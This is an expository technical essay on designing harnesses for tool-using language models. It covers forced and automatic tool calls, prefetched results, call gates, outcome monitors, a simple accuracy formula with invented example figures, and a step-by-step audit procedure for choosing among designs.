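Forcing a tool call stops the model from skipping the tool when it needs it, but also makes the model call it when it doesn't. This is why forcing raised some scores and lowered others when Wu and colleagues tested it. Some interfaces no longer allow forced calls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. For those three models, the *Cookbook* suggests the automatic setting with an instruction that names the tool. Anthropic's *define tools* explains that the interface forces a call by writing the start of the model's reply, so the model cannot write an explanation first. That could reduce accuracy on a base-rate problem told as a story, where the model has to work out the inputs before it can enter them.

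Less drastic changes can also raise the call rate. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models questions that a tool could often answer exactly, such as how many heavy atoms a molecule has, each under five wordings of the instruction. In one test with three of the models, the harness rejected the first answer that came without a call. Qwen3-8B's call rate rose from 84% to 99% and Phi-4's from 50% to 77%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 89% to 91%. A different description of the tools worked better, bringing all three to at least 94%. Qwen, Llama and a Mistral model called a tool every time when the tools used the models' built-in call format.

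The harness can also run the tool first and put the result in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to call it. On the molecule questions, Phi-4 was right 57% of the time when it reasoned without tools, 75% when it could call them and 98% when the prompt already contained the tool's report. Supplying everything at once also largely removed the effect of document order in Xiao and Yu's search experiment. But models tend to follow the supplied results even when they are wrong. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put errors in 27% of the molecule reports and 20% of a set of reports on networks, accuracy fell by up to 26 points, about as much as it would if a model copied every report.

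A template fixes the query. For the Bayes calculator, the harness could look up the prevalence in a table of patient groups, and the model would pick the group. A format check, such as OpenAI's strict setting, would still accept a wrong number. When Gurram replaced one input with a wrong value in the right format, the error rate rose by 22.0 points overall, and by 44.7 points where the altered call ran without an error.

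Context unrelated to the question can also affect the inputs a model writes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models made worse tool calls when their context contained stored memories that leaned towards, for example, impatience or thrift. The effect remained when the memories came from an unrelated scenario, though for GPT-5.4 it was less than half as large. A template prevents this for the inputs it fixes, but it covers only questions that the developer foresaw.

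*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) divides the work similarly for detecting Alzheimer's disease. A language model interprets what the patient said, and ordinary functions do all the counting. The models still sometimes made up evidence for a wrong score, so a second model checks each result against the transcript.

Software can copy the result into the answer as well. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial agent that finds flights users can book with airline points. In one version, the model received the whole table of flights and rewrote it whenever the user asked for a change, such as showing only afternoon departures. In the other, the harness stored the table, the model wrote the filter settings, and ordinary code selected and displayed the rows. Over 24 scripted conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run three times,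 the rewriting version got 45.7% of turns completely right and the copying version got 92.3%.

The rewriting version's accuracy fell from 83% on tables of 5 rows to 6% on tables of 100, while the copying version made no mistakes in 93 runs. In 96 of 99 failed turns that Hoang checked by hand, every row was real but the selection was wrong, as when the model listed 55 of 74 flights. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the versions narrowed to 20.6 points. Wrong filter settings caused 22 of the copying version's 26 failures, so the query was the main source of error once the last step was taken from the model.

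Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the scoring gives a table no credit if one row is missing. With partial credit, the two versions scored 82.7% and 98.2%. A single number such as 0.092 is also much easier to repeat than 100 rows, so for a tool like the Bayes calculator, copying would mainly prevent overrides.

### How much the tool's output should settle

A developer can leave the answer to the model but make the tool's output easier to use. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) varied how many reasoning steps the model needed to get from a tool's report to the answer. One task was to say whether a piece moves to a major or a minor key. They asked about matched pairs of pieces and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

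When the report stated whether the new key was major or minor, all five models scored 100%. When it named only the key, such as D major, the three open models scored between 57% and 81%, although all three could say that D major is a major key when asked directly. When it gave only a chord that implies the key, the open models scored between 0% and 26%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86%. But when the researchers reversed the stated conclusion, every model followed the false statement in every pair. Stating the conclusion therefore suits tools that are rarely wrong, because models adopt the conclusion whether it is right or wrong.

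A tool's output can also mislead by omission. In one case in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool reported finding 20 documents but left out that there were 4,752 further matches. A second model that checks the answer against that output will approve the same mistake. In 1,200 runs across three model families, adding the missing facts about totals, search coverage and estimated values cut unsupported claims by 62 to 92 points. Labels worked less well at stopping agents from using document numbers as scan numbers, which they kept doing even when the output named the numbering system.

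The remaining option is to leave the step to the model and add a check in the harness, such as the searches for invented values described earlier. Another check can prevent careless retries when a tool completes an action but still returns an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks the actual state before allowing a retry. A tool that makes random draws needs this protection, because a model that receives two draws could choose which one to report.

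### A formula for final accuracy

Five rates are enough for a rough comparison of these designs:

- a is the model's closed-book accuracy
- c is the share of questions on which a call runs
- g is the chance that the returned result is correct
- u is the chance that the model adopts a correct result
- w is the chance that it adopts a wrong one

Suppose that a model which rejects a result gives its closed-book answer instead. Its final accuracy is then

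A = (1 − c)a + c[gu + g(1 − u)a + (1 − g)(1 − w)a]

The first term covers questions where the model doesn't call the tool. The terms in brackets cover the three ways it can be right after a call. It can accept a correct result, reject a correct result but still answer correctly, or reject a wrong result and answer correctly on its own.

Take an invented example with c = 0.8, g = 0.9, u = 0.9 and w = 0.85, in which a bias leaves the model right on only 30% of questions. The first term is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The brackets contain 0.81 + 0.027 + 0.0045 = 0.8415, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.673. Adding the two terms gives a final accuracy of 0.73. Forcing every call sets c to 1, and automatic adoption, where software copies every result, sets u and w to 1 as well.

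| Design (invented figures) | Accuracy if a = 0.30 | Accuracy if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Model chooses when to call and what to adopt | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Forced call, model chooses what to adopt | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Forced call, automatic adoption | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step that the harness takes over makes the biased model more accurate and the accurate model less accurate. The accurate model does worse with any of the three designs than with no tool.

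Subtracting a from the formula and collecting terms shows why:

A − a = c[gu(1 − a) − (1 − g)wa]

The first product is the share of calls in which a correct tool result replaces a wrong model answer, and the second is the share in which a wrong tool result replaces a right one. An accurate model gives few wrong answers for the tool to correct and many right answers that the tool could replace with wrong ones.

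Under automatic adoption, c, u and w are all 1, so the formula reduces to A = g. Automatic adoption beats having no tool only if g > a. For example, a tool that is right 90% of the time helps any model that is right less often than that on the same questions.

If the model can reject the tool's results, a forced call helps when a is below gu / [gu + (1 − g)w]. This is the share of adopted results that are correct, about 0.905 in the example. Letting the model reject results beats automatic adoption only when a is above the share of rejected results that are correct. Here the model rejects 9 correct results and 1.5 wrong ones in every 100 calls, so that share is about 0.857. Automatic adoption is therefore best when a is below 0.857, letting the model decide is best in the narrow range between 0.857 and 0.905, and not using the tool is best above 0.905. The middle range would be wider for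 a model that was better at telling correct results from wrong ones.

### What the independence assumptions hide

The formula assumes that the model calls the tool equally often on questions it would get right and wrong on its own. Under that assumption, letting the model choose when to call can never be the best design, because the resulting accuracy falls between that of never calling and always calling. In practice, the model may call more often on questions it would get wrong, or more often on those it would get right. The 0.95 model in the example would rise to about 0.99 accuracy if it called only on the 5% of questions it gets wrong, and fall to about 0.87 if it called only on the 95% it gets right.

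Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a version that avoids this assumption. It averages the accuracy of runs with a call and runs without one, weighted by how often each occurs. It always reproduces the observed overall accuracy, but it cannot predict how more calls would change that accuracy, because the questions now answered without a call may differ from the rest.

Forcing can change g for the same reason. If a model has been skipping questions for which it can't write a good query, a tool might return correct results in 90% of the model's voluntary calls but in far fewer of the extra calls. A developer therefore needs to measure g with forced calls. Shared errors don't affect the comparison of g with a, but they do matter in designs that let the model reject a result. If the tool fails only on questions the model would also have got wrong, its wrong results can't replace correct answers.

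Overall averages can also hide opposite effects. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's music questions, the tool that counted bars was right on 99% of items, while the tool that identified the key was right on 63%. Access to the tools improved accuracy on bar counts but lowered it by 4 to 10 points on keys. The break-even comparison should therefore be made separately for each type of question.

Bias can make the assumption about adoption false. A biased model may reject correct results mainly when they contradict its own wrong answer, and in those cases it falls back on that wrong answer. In the example with a = 0.30, this would lower the accuracy of forced calls from 0.84 to 0.81.

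The most doubtful assumption is that a model does as well after rejecting a tool's result as it would have without the tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Tools All We Need?* by adding plausible but irrelevant text to school maths problems and changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
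| Tool-call style of prompt, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The calculator raised accuracy by 21 to 28 points over an empty tool. But the calling procedure lowered accuracy by more than that, so every model did better with no tool at all. The empty tool probably exaggerates this loss, since a model that keeps waiting for a useful result may do worse than one that rejects a single bad result. The loss also depends on the task, and was less than a point for GPT-4.1-mini on questions that required finding facts in several documents.

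If the accurate model in the invented example were right only 0.50 of the time after rejecting a result, instead of 0.95, its accuracy with forced calls would be 0.86 instead of 0.91. A harness can avoid this loss by collecting the closed-book answer in a separate run and using that answer whenever it discards a result.

### Blocking calls before they run

*ToolGate* describes a design in which the model still proposes each tool call, but a small program intercepts the call and decides whether to run it. The models answered questions about images and could use tools that read text, detect objects, crop the picture or estimate depth. To measure how much the calls helped, the researchers made Qwen3-VL-30B choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the other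 78.3%, the choice did not change.

The gate takes the question, the earlier steps and the proposed call, and estimates the probability that the call is worth running. If the probability is below 0.5, the harness skips the call and returns a fixed message saying so, and the model continues. In the training data, a call is labeled worth running only if it corrected a wrong answer in a run that ended correctly, so calls whose benefit comes later are labeled not worth running.

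| Model and method | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, no gate | 2.73 | 70.8% |
| 30B, gate trained on other tests | 1.00 | 71.2% |
| 30B, gate trained on the same tests | 1.02 | 72.5% |
| 30B, instruction to use tools sparingly | 2.40 | 69.8% |
| 30B, model rates each call's worth | 5.88 | 60.0% |
| 235B, no gate | 1.34 | 75.2% |
| 235B, gate trained on other tests | 0.20 | 75.3% |
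| 235B, gate trained on the same tests | not published | 73.9% |

The gate mainly saves money by cutting the number of tokens by about a third. Accuracy stayed nearly level, as one would expect when most calls change nothing. The largest gain, 1.65 points, is somewhat suspect because there were almost exactly as many training runs as questions in four of the five tests, so the gate had probably seen runs on the questions it was later tested on. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

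A simpler gate that used only which tool the model tried to call reached 72.1%. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by measuring which tools help on which tasks and removing the others. Asking the model to judge each call was the worst option, since it more than doubled the number of calls and lowered accuracy by almost 11 points.

### Pointing to another tool after a bad result

Unlike a gate, which acts before a call, the check in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) runs after the call and looks for results that are in the right format but wrong, such as a negative price. The program learns rules from ordinary runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a flight number in the result matches the one in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the harness still passes it to the model, but adds a note, which the model can ignore, that names the broken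 rule and lists other tools it could use.

They tested it on 80 multi-step tasks with planted faults, using four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The share of runs that completed the task rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a simulated shop, one DeepSeek model completed 20 of 50 tasks involving an impossible order status, up from 6. When the fault was a total that did not add up, the same model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the note.

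A further experiment tested the parts of the note separately. Two DeepSeek models each did 57 tasks, and this time the warning came with every tool result, whether or not the result looked suspicious.

| What came with each tool result | Tasks completed (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| A warning that the result might be unreliable | 30 |
| The same warning and a list of other tools | 43 |

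The list of tools added 11.4 points, while a warning alone had no detectable effect. In another comparison, naming the exact fault worked no better than a general caution when both came with the same list. These null results are weak evidence, since the experiments could easily have missed effects smaller than about 18 points.

In terms of the formula, the list gives the model a better fallback than its own answer. This matters most when the model is biased, because rejecting a bad result helps little if the model's own answer is right 30% of the time. If a second tool were right on 90% of the rejected cases in the invented example, forced calls would reach 0.90 instead of 0.84.

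A developer should first check two limits of the monitor. It caught only about 46% of a set of faults written by someone who had not seen its rules. It did well on impossible values and badly on errors inside ordinary text, and the notes did not raise completion in that test. In runs without faults, the model completed 74 of 114 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. On the most pessimistic reading of both results, faults would have to occur in about 32% of runs before the monitor was sure to do more good than harm.

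### An audit procedure

A developer can choose among these designs by measuring the rates in the formula on questions that come from actual use and have known answers. The set should include questions where the bias pulls towards a wrong answer and questions where it does not, because the two groups can have very different values of a. The developer should set some questions aside for the final comparison and run the rest in several wordings, more than once per wording.

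1. Run the six conditions below, keeping the model and the questions fixed.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No tool | Closed-book accuracy, a |
| A tool that always returns "no information" | What the calling procedure costs |
| A correct result in place of the tool's own | Adoption of correct results, u |
| A plausible wrong result in place of the tool's own | Adoption of wrong results, w |
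| Real tool, forced call | Accuracy of the returned results, g |
| Real tool, free choice | Call rate, c, and the accuracy to improve on |

2. Log every request with its inputs, whether it ran, exactly what the tool returned, what part of that reached the model, and the final answer. Log repeated calls and runs that hit a limit too. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning the logged calls separates wrong inputs from results that got lost on the way, as Zhang and colleagues did with their chemistry simulator.

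3. Estimate u and w from accuracy rather than by counting matches, because an answer that agrees with a correct result may simply be the model's own. If R is the accuracy after a correct result, then u = (R − a) / (1 − a). For a = 0.30 and R = 0.93, u is 0.9. For wrong results, let V be the accuracy after one, so that w = 1 − V / a. When a is close to 1, u is hard to measure but also hardly matters.

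4. Check w by counting answers that match the planted value. A model may call again and receive a different wrong number, so Yang and colleagues counted a match with any corrupted number from the run. Planted errors are necessary because natural ones are too rare. If a tool is right 90% of the time, 200 calls yield only about 20 wrong results, and an estimate of 85% from 20 cases could be off by 16 points either way.

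5. Put the rates into the formula and compare its prediction with the accuracy measured under free choice. A large gap means that one of the assumptions fails. The likeliest causes are calls that cluster on easy or hard questions, and a fallback worse than the closed-book answer.

The third condition also helps locate a fault. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the right answer, Qwen3-4B rose from 52.1% to 89.2%, so most of its errors came from its inputs to the calculator. GPT-4.1-mini rose only from 76.6% to 82.2%, well below its 90.7% without a tool, so supplying better results would not have been enough.

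| What the audit finds | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| Few calls where calls help | Use the built-in call format, rewrite the tool's description, then force the call or run the tool in advance |
| Many calls where calls do not help | Withdraw the tool for that type of question, or add a gate |
| Wrong results from wrong inputs | Use a template, required fields or values taken from records |
| Wrong results from right inputs | Replace the tool or add a second source, and drop the tool if g stays below a |
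| Correct results that never reach the model | Put the full result in the context |
| Low adoption of correct results | Have the tool state the conclusion, or let software copy the result |
| High adoption of wrong results | Turn impossible values into errors and list other tools |
| Low accuracy with an empty tool | Collect the closed-book answer separately and fall back on it |

Each repair requires rerunning all the conditions, because it can change the other rates. A tool that states its conclusion will probably raise w along with u, and a forced call may lower g by adding questions that the model cannot put to the tool correctly. Results on the questions set aside at the start then show whether the repaired design beats the model without a tool.
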